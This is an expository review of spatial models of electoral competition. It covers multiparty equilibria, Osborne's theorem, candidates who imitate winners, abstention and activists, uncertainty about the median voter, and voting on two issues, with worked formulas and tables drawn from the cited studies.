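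Unequal camps can be stable if the electorate has two peaks. Suppose two parties at the left-hand peak win 30% each and two at the right-hand peak win 20% each. A party on the right could get almost 30% by moving next to the left-hand pair, but its former partner would then win 40%. The party would be ten points behind the leader either way. Mellacher finds that four margin maximisers can stay at the peaks if the smaller camp has at least two thirds as many votes as the larger one. This assumes that a losing party has to keep running.

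In the normal electorate, the four-party equilibrium lasts only if no other party can enter. A fifth party at the median would win 26.4% and leave the others with 18.4% each. Voters could also end the equilibrium without any party moving. Supporters of A and B like both parties equally, so if a few switched from A to B, B would win. Mellacher considers this kind of strategic voting a more likely reason than the parties' behaviour that multiparty systems are rare under plurality rule.

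### What Osborne's theorem rules out

Osborne proved that if three or more margin-maximising parties choose positions at the same time, the Hotelling-Downs model has no equilibrium for "almost every" single-peaked electorate. This confirmed, for such electorates, the political scientist Gary Cox's 1990 conjecture that equilibria would generally fail to exist. Researchers often cite Osborne's article as proof that the model has no equilibrium with more than two parties, but this theorem is narrower.

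"Almost every" is used in the technical sense that the exceptions, distributions whose quartiles are equally far from the median, are a negligible part of all possible distributions. A tiny change to one side of such a distribution is usually enough to make one quartile farther from the median than the other. However, the exceptions include the normal distribution and every other symmetric distribution, which modellers use most.

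Mellacher objects that later writers dropped the qualification, and quotes one who describes the exceptions as "pathological cases". The normal example does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that this description is misleading. Osborne had also allowed for such an example, noting that when candidates may stay out of the race, four can be in equilibrium in a single-peaked electorate only if it is symmetric and its peak is not too high, and five or more never can. Mellacher's conditions are slightly more general, since they require only the quartiles to be symmetric, but the two accounts agree about the normal electorate.

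In a simulation of that electorate, three parties therefore have no equilibrium, whether they maximise votes or margins. Four have one only if they maximise margins, and five or more have none under either goal.

### Candidates who can stay out

The equilibrium changes again if potential candidates can decide whether and when to run. In the second half of Osborne's article, each candidate may enter at any time but cannot move afterwards, and would rather stay out than lose. With three potential candidates and a symmetric, single-peaked electorate, in the only equilibrium one enters at the median immediately and the other two stay out.

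The possibility of a third candidate deters the second from entering. Suppose the first is at zero in the normal electorate and the second enters at +0.5. The third can then enter at −0.1 and win with 48%, against 40% for the second and 12% for the first. The second would foresee this and stay out. With four or five potential candidates, Osborne finds an equilibrium in which all but two enter at the median.

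Rosenthal (2016), in *Stochastic Simulation of Sequential Game-Theory Voting Models*, simulated a related game in which parties decide in a fixed order, with uniformly distributed voters. Osborne had conjectured that only the first and last parties would enter, both at the median, and the simulations matched this for up to seven parties. At first, the program drew new positions from continuous distributions, so it never landed exactly on the median, and the next party could always find a position slightly closer. Rosenthal solved this by giving each party a small chance of trying the median itself.

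In both models, the median is more attractive when many rivals could enter the race, but less attractive when many actually do. A simulation in which eight parties must always run is therefore a poor guide to one in which they can choose whether to run.

### Candidates who copy winners

These results all concern parties that choose their best move. *Replicating Electoral Success*, by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues, studies candidates who only imitate previous winners. Each generation has a very large number of elections, all with the same number of candidates. Each candidate takes the position of a randomly chosen winner from the previous generation. Voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

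A proof shows that these candidates converge when up to four compete in each election, but not when five or more do. It assumes that the candidates start from a symmetric distribution, with some of them near the centre.

The two-candidate case has an exact formula. The candidate closer to the centre wins, so a winner can be more than a given distance from the centre only if both candidates are. If D₀ is the fraction of candidates who start beyond that distance, the fraction after t generations is

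Dₜ = D₀^(2^t),

which means that the fraction is squared in every generation. The formula works for any symmetric electorate. If candidates in the normal electorate start with the same distribution as the voters, about 62% of them are more than half a standard deviation from the centre. This falls to 38% after one generation, 15% after two and 2% after three.

Convergence is also fast with three candidates, but much slower with four. This is because candidates in the middle lose votes on both sides. In the uniform electorate, a candidate between two others wins a share of the vote equal to half the distance between them. If all the candidates are between 0.25 and 0.75, that share is always less than a quarter, while the leftmost and rightmost candidates each win more than a quarter, so one of those two always wins the election.

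A candidate at the exact centre is therefore successful only if all the others are on the same side. With k candidates, the probability of this is (1/2)^(k−2). If position made no difference, each candidate would win with probability 1/k. Comparing the two shows whether central positions become more common or less:

| Candidates per election | Chance that a central candidate wins | Chance if position made no difference | Change in central density per generation |
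|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | Doubles |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Rises by half |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Stays the same |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/5 | Falls by three eighths |
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/6 | Falls by five eighths |

Four candidates is the borderline case. The density at the exact centre stays constant, but the candidates still converge, gathering in two spikes, one on each side, that move ever closer to the centre. With five or more candidates who all start between 0.25 and 0.75, a gap opens in the middle. If they start evenly spread over that range, the region from 0.34 to 0.66 eventually empties.

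The table also applies to the normal electorate if all candidates start within about 0.65 of the centre. Within that range, an outermost candidate always beats one in between, for the same reason that the middle party in the three-party example kept jumping to the outside.

### How far the copying result extends

Real candidates do not all copy winners, so Tomlinson and colleagues let a small fraction choose positions at random in each election. The results still differ between elections with four candidates and those with five. If 1% of candidates choose at random, in the long run at most 2% of winners in two-candidate elections are outside any band around the centre, however narrow. For three candidates the limit is 3%. With four, a narrower band requires a smaller fraction of candidates choosing at random.

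Small errors in copying left the pattern unchanged in simulations, but larger ones could produce a single central cluster even with six candidates. A modeller who adds noise to prevent convergence may therefore cause it instead.

The proofs assume uniformly distributed voters, but Tomlinson and colleagues also simulated three other symmetric electorates: one with a single central peak, one with two peaks, and one with most voters near the extremes. In all three, the candidates converged with up to four per election but not with five or more. The single-peaked electorate is the closest to a normal distribution. With five candidates per election, it produced two clusters, as the uniform electorate did, but they were noticeably closer to the centre. Two clusters near the centre of a bell-shaped electorate might look like incomplete convergence, so it helps to check whether the gap between them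 is still shrinking.

In the uniform electorate, five, six and seven candidates tended to cluster near 0.25 and 0.75, although the results for six and seven were sensitive to small imbalances in the random draws. Eight candidates seemed to form four clusters, which the paper does not explain.

The result depends on candidates copying only winners. When candidates could also copy runners-up, elections with three or four candidates no longer converged and usually produced two clusters. The runner-up is often at the opposite end of the field from the winner, so copying both preserves positions that copying only winners would eliminate.

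### Why copying converges when equilibrium analysis does not

Three candidates who choose their positions by copying converge on the centre, but three vote maximisers at the centre would immediately leave it. These results are compatible because the first describes where copying leads, while the second depends on whether one party can do better by moving when its rivals stay still, which is the test for an equilibrium. With both rivals at zero, a party at +0.1 wins 48% of the vote and the election, so three parties at the median are not in equilibrium.

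A copying candidate cannot respond to its opponents in this way because it does not know where they will be. Its position spreads only if it wins often enough against opponents drawn from the whole population. With three candidates in an already fairly moderate field, a central position loses whenever the other two are on opposite sides, but it still wins half the time, which is better than the average of one in three. A position slightly to the right of centre was so attractive in the equilibrium test because both opponents were at zero, but a copying candidate has no guarantee of facing two such opponents.

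The equilibrium also depends on how votes are divided when parties stand at the same point. In a 1987 analysis of elections with several candidates, Cox split the votes equally among those at the same point. For uniform voters and three or more margin maximisers, who also care about their leads over weaker rivals, Cox found an equilibrium only when the number of candidates was even, with evenly spaced pairs. Tomlinson and colleagues instead gave all the voters to the left of a shared position to one randomly chosen candidate there and all those to the right to another, as would happen if the candidates were very slightly apart. Under this rule, all the candidates standing at the centre is an equilibrium, however many there are, because anyone who moves away loses to the candidate who receives the whole opposite half.

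Rosenthal (2017) obtains the same equilibrium by other means. If a random draw leaves only one candidate at each position before the vote, or if the top two go to a runoff, no candidate gains by leaving the median, however many are running. A programmer may choose these rules without much thought, but they can determine whether the median is stable.

Copying candidates almost never share an exact position if they start from a continuous distribution, so the rule for ties does not affect the convergence result. But if a large enough share of candidates starts at exactly 0.5 and ties follow the left-right rule, even elections with five or more candidates converge to 0.5. A program that starts many candidates at the centre may therefore keep them there for reasons that have little to do with competition.

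### Simulated vote maximisers on a line

Campbell and Ackland also ran their trial-and-error search with more than two vote maximisers. With evenly spread voters on a single line, the average distance from the centre over 2,000 steps was as follows, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Parties | Spread when parties may pass each other | Spread when they may not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.068 (0.005) | 0.09 (0.01) |
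| 3 | 0.34 (0.03) | 0.43 (0.03) |
| 4 | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.43 (0.05) |
| 5 | 0.37 (0.01) | 0.37 (0.09) |

Adding a third party increased the spread about fivefold. Adding a fourth and a fifth made little difference, and the changes are within the margin of error. The effect of letting parties pass is also uncertain. With three parties, the spread was 0.09 higher when they could not pass, which is about twice the standard error of the difference. With five parties, there was no difference.

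These distances are in units of the line itself, not standard deviations. The description of the method suggests that the line runs from −1 to +1. If so, a spread of 0.34 is about 0.6 standard deviations, and parties placed at random would be 0.5 from the centre on average. The three parties were some way from the centre, but closer to it than they would be if placed at random.

Campbell and Ackland's explanation of the three-party result is much like the equilibrium proof. The two outer parties gain votes by moving inward. Once one of them is more than a third of the line's length from the end on its side, a rival can jump to its outer side and take more than a third of the vote. If parties cannot pass one another, the middle party must stay between its neighbours, but it can still crowd them and push them outward.

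Part of this behaviour occurs only in a uniform electorate. When a party between two others moves without passing either, it gains exactly as many voters on one side as it loses on the other. The program accepts every move that loses no votes, so the inside party drifts at random. In a normal electorate, the same party would usually gain votes by moving towards the peak, so it would tend to drift that way. The spread should still jump when a third party is added, since three vote maximisers have no equilibrium in any electorate, but the jump could be much larger or smaller. Mellacher, whose own simulations include normally distributed voters, tests whether parties ever stop moving and finds that they do so much more often when distant voters abstain and parties can move only one step at a time.

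## Abstention, activists and limits on how parties move

The results so far mostly assume that everyone votes and that parties can take any position. Downs assumed neither, as he let extremist voters abstain and did not let parties move past each other. Grofman stresses the abstention. Mellacher stresses both abstention and the limit on movement, and argues that later models dropped them because they are hard to handle algebraically and because Downs himself played them down. Political scientists call it abstention from alienation when voters stay home because even the nearest party is too far from their views.

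Hotelling made a similar point in a passage that Börgers and colleagues quote. He says that a shop may gain more from distant customers by moving towards them than it loses by leaving nearby business to its rival.

### When voters stay home

Suppose that voters in the standard normal electorate support the nearer of two parties, but abstain if it is more than a distance r away. If the left party is at a and the right party is at b, less than 2r apart, the right party's votes come from everyone between the midpoint and b + r:

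V = F(b + r) − F((a + b)/2).

If the right party moves outward by a small distance d, the outer boundary of its territory moves by d, but the midpoint moves by only d/2. The party therefore gains φ(b + r) × d votes and loses ½φ((a + b)/2) × d, where φ is the height of the bell curve. A party that wants the largest raw count of votes compares the two:

1. With both parties at zero, moving outward pays if φ(r) is greater than ½φ(0).
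2. Since φ(r)/φ(0) = e^(−r²/2), this means that r²/2 must be less than ln 2, so r must be less than about 1.18.
3. If the parties move apart to −c and +c, the midpoint stays at zero. They stop when φ(c + r) = ½φ(0), which gives c = 1.18 − r.
4. For r = 0.8, c is about 0.38.

The third step works only while the parties' territories overlap. If r is below about 0.59, the parties move apart until their territories just touch at zero, which puts them at −r and +r. If they moved farther apart, each would lose more voters near the centre than it gained farther out.

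| Voting range r | Symmetric resting positions | Turnout there | Turnout if both stood at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 87% | 87% |
| 1.0 | ±0.18 | 76% | 68% |
| 0.8 | ±0.38 | 76% | 58% |
| 0.6 | ±0.58 | 76% | 45% |
| 0.4 | ±0.40 | 58% | 31% |
| 0.2 | ±0.20 | 31% | 16% |

As voters become less tolerant, the gap between the parties first widens, then narrows. When the tolerance range r is very small, the parties no longer compete for the same voters, and each can stand near the centre without taking the other's voters. At shorter ranges, the parties can also settle in lopsided positions. With r = 0.4, for example, one party can stay at zero and the other at +0.8, so the mean position in a single run need not be zero.

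### Raw votes, share and margin

The result changes if the parties want the largest margin or the largest share of ballots cast. Suppose r = 0.8 and both parties are at zero, where each gets the votes of 28.8% of the electorate. A party that wants as many votes as possible would move to about 0.39, which raises its vote to 30.6% of the electorate. But its rival, now alone at the centre, rises to 36.6%. The party that moved loses the election despite gaining votes, and its share of ballots cast falls from 50% to 45.5%.

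A party that maximises its margin stays at the median in this electorate for every value of r. Each voter it loses at the midpoint goes to its rival, so a small outward move changes its margin by φ(r) − φ(0), which is always negative. A party that maximises its vote share also stays there, because with two parties a negative margin means less than half the votes cast.

When voters can abstain, the shape of the electorate affects whether parties stay at the median, which it does not do when everyone votes. In the two-humped electorate, which has few voters at the centre, parties that maximise their raw vote count leave the median if r is below 2.0, and parties that maximise their margin or vote share leave if r is below about 1.81.

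Wolf and Meir study a different reason for abstaining. In their model, people vote only if the difference between the two candidates is worth the cost of voting. If both candidates take the same position, nobody has a reason to vote, so candidates who want votes must take different positions. (Wolf and Meir define vote share as a fraction of the whole electorate, so it is equivalent to a raw vote count.) When costs are uniformly distributed and opinion is distributed symmetrically and fairly evenly, candidates at the first and third quartiles are in equilibrium. If voters are evenly spread, adding alienation moves the candidates farther apart. In the model, only competing for the margin brings them closer together.

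Wolf and Meir also prove that polarisation depends on the proportional change in turnout when the candidates move slightly apart, not on the level of turnout itself. They show that voting can become more burdensome and turnout can fall while the candidates move closer together. Similarly, in the normal example, turnout stays at 76% as r falls from 1.18 to 0.59, while the parties move from zero to ±0.59.

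### Small steps instead of leaps

Downs barred parties from leaping over one another because he thought that a party which changed its ideology too freely would lose credibility. Mellacher finds the rule unsatisfactory because Downs did not say whether two parties may share a position. If they may not, then when two parties are on the same side of the median, the one closer to the median can never lose and has no reason to move, so the two could settle at many different positions. If they may, a party squeezed between two others can escape by taking the position of one of them, and three parties never settle.

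Mellacher instead lets each party move only one small step at a time. Expert surveys of European parties support this, as they very rarely record dramatic changes of position. The two rules can lead to different results even with two parties. Parties that approach each other from −0.5 and +1 at equal speeds get stuck at 0.25 if they may not pass, but with small steps they can overtake each other until they reach the median.

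With abstention, parties may stop away from the median voter. In the exponential electorate, where the median voter is at 0.69, two margin-maximising parties with a voting range of 0.8 meet at 0.44. This is the median of the people who vote, because those on the far right stay home. Mellacher says that missing the median voter in this way requires both abstention and small steps. In this example abstention is enough, since neither party could gain by a jump of any size.

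### Mellacher's simulations

Mellacher then tested how often larger party systems settle down. The program places voters and parties on 21 positions, from −10 to +10, and varies the following:

- **Electorates.** There are 3,000, a third of them drawn from a uniform distribution, a third from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, and a third from one with a standard deviation of 12. In the last group, the program moves voters who fall outside the limits to the nearest end, which typically creates large blocs on the left, in the centre and on the right.
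- **Parties.** Between four and eight compete.
- **Voting range.** Voters abstain if the nearest party is more than 5, 10 or 21 positions away. Nobody abstains at 21, since the whole line is only 20 long.
- **Goals.** Parties maximise either their share of ballots cast or their margin.
- **Movement.** Parties either move one position at a time or choose any position they like.

This gives 180,000 combinations. For each one, the program ran 500 simulations of 100 rounds from random starting positions and recorded whether the parties reached an equilibrium in at least one simulation.

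Among share maximisers, equilibria were much more common when voters had a fairly short range and parties moved in small steps than in the classical version with full turnout and free movement. Among margin maximisers, the movement rule and the voting range both mattered most with five or seven parties. This may be because an even number of parties can often settle in pairs, as in Mellacher's four-party example, while an odd number leaves one party without a partner.

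The effect of small steps is partly built into the test, because a party that cannot gain by moving anywhere cannot gain by moving one position. Every equilibrium under free movement is therefore also an equilibrium under small steps, but the reverse is not true. For example, if nearly all voters are at the two ends of the line and will not vote for a distant party, both parties can be stuck at the left-hand end because the first steps to the right gain nothing. A party that could jump to the right-hand end would have all the voters there to itself.

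Mellacher counts equilibria but does not measure how far the parties in them are from the centre. In the same polarised electorate, the parties can both settle on the left, both on the right, or one at each end. All three outcomes count equally as equilibria, although only the last has a mean position at the centre. An electorate also counts as having an equilibrium if one run in 500 reaches it, so a high frequency of electorates with equilibria does not mean that a typical run settles.

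One of Mellacher's examples shows how the possibility of abstention can keep parties apart even when everyone votes. Three parties compete for voters who are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and will vote for a party no more than 1/6 away. The parties can settle at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, where their ranges cover the whole line without overlapping. Turnout is then 100%, but a party that moved would lose voters at one edge of its range and could gain only voters already within another party's range.

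### Polarised electorates

Jones, Sirianni and Fu (2021), in *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem*, combine abstention with polarised opinion and the appeal of extreme third parties. Policy runs from 0 to 1, and the electorate consists of two bell-shaped groups at equal distances from the centre. Each voter has four options, and chooses each with a probability proportional to its score. For a voter at v and candidates at b and r, the scores are:

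- Voting for the left candidate: 1/|b − v|^P
- Voting for the right candidate: 1/|r − v|^P
- Staying home: Q × (1 − the difference between her distances to the two candidates)
- Voting for a third party: 1/(1 − v)^R + 1/v^R

P and R set the appeal of the main candidates and the third parties, and Q sets the appeal of staying home. Jones and colleagues mostly use P = 2, Q = 30 and R = 1. With candidates at 0.3 and 0.7, a voter at 0.5 then has a 30% chance of supporting each candidate and a 36% chance of staying home. A voter at 0.1 has a 44% chance of supporting the left candidate, a 32% chance of staying home and a 20% chance of choosing a third party. The candidates can lose votes both in the middle and at the extremes.

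The candidates change their positions gradually to increase their raw votes. Depending on how far apart the two groups of voters are and how widely opinion varies within each group, the candidates converge on the median, settle between the centre and the two groups' peaks of opinion, or become more extreme than those peaks.

In a simplified version with two candidates and third parties fixed at 0 and 1, everyone votes for the nearest option. If opinion within each group has a standard deviation of 0.1, the candidates leave the median once the groups' centres are about 0.31 apart. When that gap exceeds about 0.39, the candidates are more extreme than the groups. The candidates separate when there are more voters halfway between the centre and a third party than at the centre. With abstention, half as many would be enough, because a candidate who moves outward shifts the boundary with abstainers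 by the full distance but the boundary with a third party by only half.

Jones and colleagues also applied the full model to two estimates of American opinion, neither of them symmetric. In the first, from a 2017 survey, the median was about 0.42 and the candidates settled at 0.25 and 0.51. In the second, based on Twitter users, the median was about 0.57 and the candidates settled at 0.20 and 0.65. The candidates' average position was therefore left of the median in both cases, at 0.38 and about 0.43. (The article also gives 0.38 for the Twitter case, which does not match the positions it reports.) So when some people abstain or choose third parties, even the prediction that the candidates' average position will be at the median can fail.

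### Sudden changes of position

Börgers and colleagues found that as voters become more willing to abstain, candidates move apart gradually in a normal electorate, but not always in a polarised one. In their model, a voter at distance z from the nearer candidate votes with probability e^(−z/γ), where γ measures loyalty. Candidates again move in whichever direction gains them votes, here measured as a raw count, at a speed that depends on the size of the gain and on each candidate's eagerness to change position.

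In the normal electorate, a candidate's gains and losses from moving off the median balance at a threshold of about γ = 1.63. At that level, a voter one standard deviation from the candidates has a 54% chance of voting, and overall turnout is about 65%. With a sharp cut-off at r = 1.18, candidates begin to leave the median when turnout is 76%, so there is no single level of turnout below which candidates should diverge.

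In the two-humped electorate, Börgers and colleagues made the left candidate ten times as eager to move as the right one. The left candidate stayed on the left when γ was 3.78 but moved all the way across to meet its rival when γ was 3.80. When the two candidates were equally eager, the change was gradual.

The jump happens because falling loyalty creates a small peak in the left candidate's vote, near its own supporters. When positions lie on a single line and everyone votes for the nearer party, a party that keeps moving towards more votes can't get stuck at a smaller peak, but with abstention it can. If the right candidate stays fixed, the left candidate would at first still win more votes immediately beside its rival than at the new peak, but it stops at the peak because it moves gradually and would have to lose votes before gaining more. A candidate that could skip the positions in between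 would stay beside its rival until loyalty fell further. A modeller should therefore try several starting positions in such a simulation before concluding that abstention alone explains where the parties end up.

*Candidate Voter Dynamics* (Borgers, Dragovic and Kirshtein, 2025) adds voters who influence one another. The distribution of voters' opinions starts with a single peak and can split into several clusters. Candidates cannot pass each other, but they can separate again after meeting. The outcome can now also change abruptly when voters become slightly more open-minded or one candidate becomes slightly more eager to move. The article gives examples of these abrupt changes but no general rule for when to expect them.

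### Activists and donors

Campbell and Ackland make turnout decline gradually with distance and then add activists, people whose influence goes beyond their own vote. If W(x) is the number of voters at x and p is the party's position, its raw vote on a single line is

V = ∫ W(x) / (1 + (x − p)²)^τ dx,

where the integral covers everyone closer to that party than to any other. A larger τ means more abstention. The line runs from −1 to 1, and a voter at a distance of 1 turns out with a probability of 71% if τ = 0.5, or 35% if τ = 1.5. To include activists, Campbell and Ackland multiply each voter's weight by her distance from the centre:

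V = ∫ W(x) |x|^(2α) / (1 + (x − p)²)^τ dx.

With α = 0.5, a voter at 0.8 has four times the weight of one at 0.2, and a voter at zero has no weight. The formula can represent donations, campaign work, influence over nominations or higher turnout among extremists.

Abstention alone pushed two parties apart when opinion was spread fairly evenly, but had little effect when opinion was sharply peaked at the centre. As in the calculation with a fixed voting range, polarisation fell again when turnout became very low. Activists alone had a small effect on a single line, but abstention and activists together could push parties almost to its ends. Campbell and Ackland describe this combined effect as more than the sum of the separate effects.

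The two-party proof helps to explain why. When everyone votes, adding equal weight to both extremes does not change the equilibrium. It does mean that a party loses fewer votes by moving away from the centre, because there are fewer weighted votes there, and this may account for the small effect of activists alone. Once distant supporters can abstain, a party has to stand near the extremes to collect the extra weight there. It also loses few votes at the centre, where the activist formula has removed most of them. The size of the combined effect therefore depends partly on a strong assumption about centrist voters.

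Campbell and Ackland compared average turnout with an index of party polarisation in 85 countries between 1993 and 2020. Countries with lower turnout tended to be more polarised, but the correlation was only −0.22 (p = 0.0448), so turnout accounts for about 5% of the variation in polarisation between countries. This is weak evidence consistent with the model, although Campbell and Ackland consider it strong support. A comparison of averages cannot separate the effect of turnout from other differences between countries. Polarisation may also affect turnout, and Campbell and Ackland cite research arguing that it brings more people to the polls because more is at stake. The theory also does not clearly predict a correlation between polarisation and the level of turnout.

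Wolf and Meir cite a study of eleven Western European countries from 1977 to 2016 that is somewhat closer to the mechanism. In it, Dreyer and Bauer found that parties became more extreme as their electorates polarised, and that they responded most strongly where turnout was low.

Money can have a similar effect to activism. In Rappaport (1999), *Extremist Funding, Centrist Voters, and Candidate Divergence*, interest groups at −1 and +1 give more to candidates who move towards them, and candidates use the money to persuade voters, so even a candidate who cares only about winning may leave the centre. Suppose that campaign spending moves the expected median voter towards a candidate at distance x from the centre by k√x. Moving away from the centre also shifts the midpoint between the candidates by x/2 in the same direction, which loses votes. The candidate's best position maximises k√x − x/2,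 which gives x = k², or 0.25 if k = 0.5. If persuasion grows with x² instead, the candidate stays at the centre while k is below 0.5 and jumps to the extreme when k rises above it.

### Parties that care about policy

Parties that want particular policies may also leave the median if they are unsure where the median voter is, accepting a somewhat lower chance of winning in exchange for a policy they like better. If a party knows the median voter's exact position, wanting a particular policy is not enough reason to move, because a rival that stays closer to the median would win and choose the policy.

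Suppose two parties have ideal positions of −1 and +1 and dislike policies in proportion to the square of their distance from those ideals. Both believe that the median voter's position follows a normal distribution centred at zero with a standard deviation of s. With platforms at −y and +y, each party wins half the time. For each unit that a party moves outward:

- it gains 2(1 − y) in satisfaction when it wins, or 1 − y on average;
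- its chance of winning falls by 0.40/(2s), and losing instead of winning costs it 4y.

These balance when 1 − y = 0.80y/s, so

y = s/(s + 0.80).

If the only uncertainty is the sampling error of a poll of 1,000 people, s is about 0.04 and the parties stand at about ±0.05. With s = 0.1 they stand at ±0.11, and with s = 0.5 at ±0.39.

This illustrates a result from Calvert (1985), summarised by Rappaport, that small departures from the assumptions behind convergence produce only small departures from convergence. Calvert concluded that convergence or near-convergence was "truly a basic property of electoral competition". Parties can still be far apart, as they are at ±0.39, but their platforms move smoothly towards zero as the uncertainty disappears. The sudden jumps in polarised electorates show that smooth change is not guaranteed once voters can abstain.

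Smirnov and Fowler (2003), in *Moving with the Mandate*, simulate parties that learn from election results. Each party starts with an estimate of the median voter's position, infers another from the last election and averages the two, giving more weight to the more reliable one. If platforms were at −0.3 and +0.3 and the left won 60% of the vote, the parties in the basic version would infer a median of −0.18. If their initial estimate was zero and equally reliable, their new estimate would be −0.09.

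Both parties then move towards the winner's side, and move farther after a bigger victory. The loser moves more than the winner. It has learned that the median voter is farther away than it thought and is also more certain where that voter is, and both changes push it towards the centre. The winner has learned that it has room to be more extreme, but greater certainty makes a risky platform less attractive. The gap between the parties is therefore usually largest after a close election, though strictly this requires the two parties' ideals to be equally far from the median. This contradicts the common idea that a narrow result leads to compromise.

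Fowler and Smirnov put similar parties into an agent-based model with 1,024 voters drawn from a standard normal distribution. The parties again have ideals of −1 and +1, and know only past election results. Each voter looks at her immediate neighbours on a grid, compares how satisfied the voters and the abstainers were with the last result, and copies the more satisfied group. Abstention therefore comes from imitation rather than alienation. In a typical run, turnout varied between 35% and 55%.

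When Fowler and Smirnov held turnout fixed, the parties soon located the median voter and converged. When turnout varied, the median of those voting changed from one election to the next, and the parties stayed apart. Abstention can therefore separate parties by making the median hard to find, even if no one abstains out of dissatisfaction with moderate parties.

Fowler and Smirnov call the divergence substantial, but the platforms were only about 0.2 apart on average, while the parties' ideals were 2 apart. In the formula above, that gap requires an uncertainty of only about 0.09, so the simulation fits Calvert's finding well. The gap grew when neighbours had similar opinions, because whole neighbourhoods then started or stopped voting together and the median became less predictable.

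## Several issues at once and voters who do not always choose the nearest party

Most of the results so far assume that policy lies on a single line, where a median always exists. With two issues, a party can move left on one and right on the other, and for any position it takes, there is usually another that a majority would prefer. If voters do not always choose the nearest party, there can again be a stable position, but it is the mean of voters' opinions rather than the median.

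### A median line in every direction

In two dimensions, one party beats another if more than half the voters are closer to it. The line halfway between the parties, at right angles to the line joining them, separates their supporters. A median line is any line with no more than half the voters on either side. With an odd number of voters, there is one in every direction. Miller shows that a position is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. If a median line misses the position, a party at the nearest point on that line would beat it.

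In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out how voters must be arranged for an unbeaten position to exist. If no two voters share an ideal point, one voter's ideal point must be at that position, and the other voters must form pairs. The two members of each pair must lie on opposite sides of the position, on a straight line through it, but they can be at different distances from it. A real set of voters will hardly ever meet this condition.

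McKelvey showed in 1976 that if every position can be beaten by another in a majority vote, a series of such votes can lead from any position to any other, including positions that every voter dislikes. Three voters are enough to show this. Suppose they stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5).

| Vote | New position | Distance from the centre | Voters who prefer it to the last position |
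|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | |
| 1 | (0, −0.9) | 0.90 | Lower left, lower right |
| 2 | (1.56, 0) | 1.56 | Top, lower right |
| 3 | (−1.56, 1.8) | 2.38 | Top, lower left |

After three votes the outcome is far outside the triangle, and all three voters prefer the starting point. McKelvey concluded that someone who knew every voter's preferences and controlled the order of votes could bring about any outcome.

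### A perfect normal electorate and a sample from it

This problem does not arise in an idealised normal electorate. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends Plott's condition to electorates described by a smooth density. When voters prefer the closer position, a point is unbeaten if and only if every wedge drawn from it contains the same fraction of voters as the wedge directly opposite.

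A two-dimensional normal distribution passes this test at its mean, because the density at any point equals the density at its mirror image through the mean. This holds even if opinions on the two issues are correlated or vary more on one issue than on the other. Every line through the mean then has half the electorate on each side, so the mean beats every other position. Two vote-seeking parties should therefore meet there, for the same reason they meet at the median of a line.

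A program that draws 1,000 voters at random from this distribution will almost never get an arrangement in which they pair off exactly, so the median lines will only nearly meet at one point. The radius of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, measures how far the lines are from meeting. Miller shows that if this radius is r, a position at distance d from the yolk's centre can lose only to positions within d + 2r of that centre. A party at the centre can therefore lose only to rivals within 2r of it.

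Miller and Godfrey (2008), in *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, collect simulated yolk sizes for voters drawn from a square with evenly spread opinion. In standard deviations, the average radii are:

| Number of voters | Radius of the yolk | Farthest position that could beat its centre |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 75 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 701 to 1,001 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
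| 2,001 (one sample) | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The yolk is slightly smaller for normally distributed voters. With about 1,000 of them, two vote-maximising parties have no exact equilibrium, but a party gains very little by moving away from the centre. Only about 2.4% of the voters lie in a strip 0.06 wide through the middle of a normal electorate, so no rival could win more than about 52% against a party at the centre of the yolk. A modeller should expect the parties to keep moving within roughly a tenth of a standard deviation of the centre rather than settle.

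McKelvey's theorem still applies to such a sample, so a chain of votes could in principle lead to any position. But each vote can move the outcome at most 2r farther from the centre, so reaching a point two standard deviations away would take at least 17 votes. Vote-seeking parties have no reason to move outward in this way, because each outward step would win only narrowly, while a position closer to the centre than a distant rival's would win easily. In Kollman and colleagues' simulations, parties used polls to search for positions across ten issues and also ended up with moderate platforms.

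A small obstacle to change is enough to stop the parties from moving. In Miller's example of 435 voters who do not form clusters, some positions are unbeaten if a challenger needs 230 votes instead of a bare majority of 218. In a simulation where parties ignore gains of less than about three percentage points, they could therefore stop moving completely.

Clustered voters cause more problems. Miller also describes 435 voters in two tight groups, 218 on the left and 217 on the right. The yolk is then much larger and lies against the inner edge of the left-hand group, and moving one voter from left to right would flip it to the other side. When a modeller samples a polarised electorate, this alone may make the parties' meeting place jump from one run to the next.

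The rule for how simulated parties move can also hide the absence of an equilibrium. If parties may change position on only one issue at a time, both can settle at the median of each issue taken separately, because no change on a single issue wins. A diagonal move, which changes position on more than one issue at once, might win, but the simulation never includes one. Miller points out that this resting point shifts if the modeller rotates the axes, whereas a true centre of opinion would stay in place.

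### Parties in rings

Campbell and Ackland avoid sampling error by storing the electorate as a density. They spread voters evenly over a square that runs from −1 to 1 on each issue and let vote-maximising parties search it for 2,000 steps. The parties' average final distance from the centre was 0.02 with two parties, 0.35 with three, 0.46 with four and 0.51 with five, compared with 0.765 for parties placed at random.

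The parties arranged themselves in a ring. With two parties, they stayed very close to the centre, on opposite sides, and drifted around it. With three, they formed a rough equilateral triangle. Larger numbers formed wider rings, with each party holding a wedge of the square, and with many parties a second ring appeared.

The size of the ring follows from a party's gains and losses when it takes a small step inwards. The step wins voters near the centre, where the wedges meet, and loses voters at the outer edges of the party's own wedge. If n parties stand at equal intervals on a ring, these cancel when the radius is

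R = cos(180°/n) × t,

where t is the average distance from the centre of the voters along the border between two wedges. In a standard normal electorate t is 0.80. In Campbell and Ackland's square it is about 0.56, although it depends on which way the borders point.

| Parties | Simulated spread in the square (standard error) | Calculated radius in the square | Calculated radius in a normal electorate |
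|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 (0.02) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 (0.06) | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.46 (0.04) | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.51 (0.03) | 0.45 | 0.65 |

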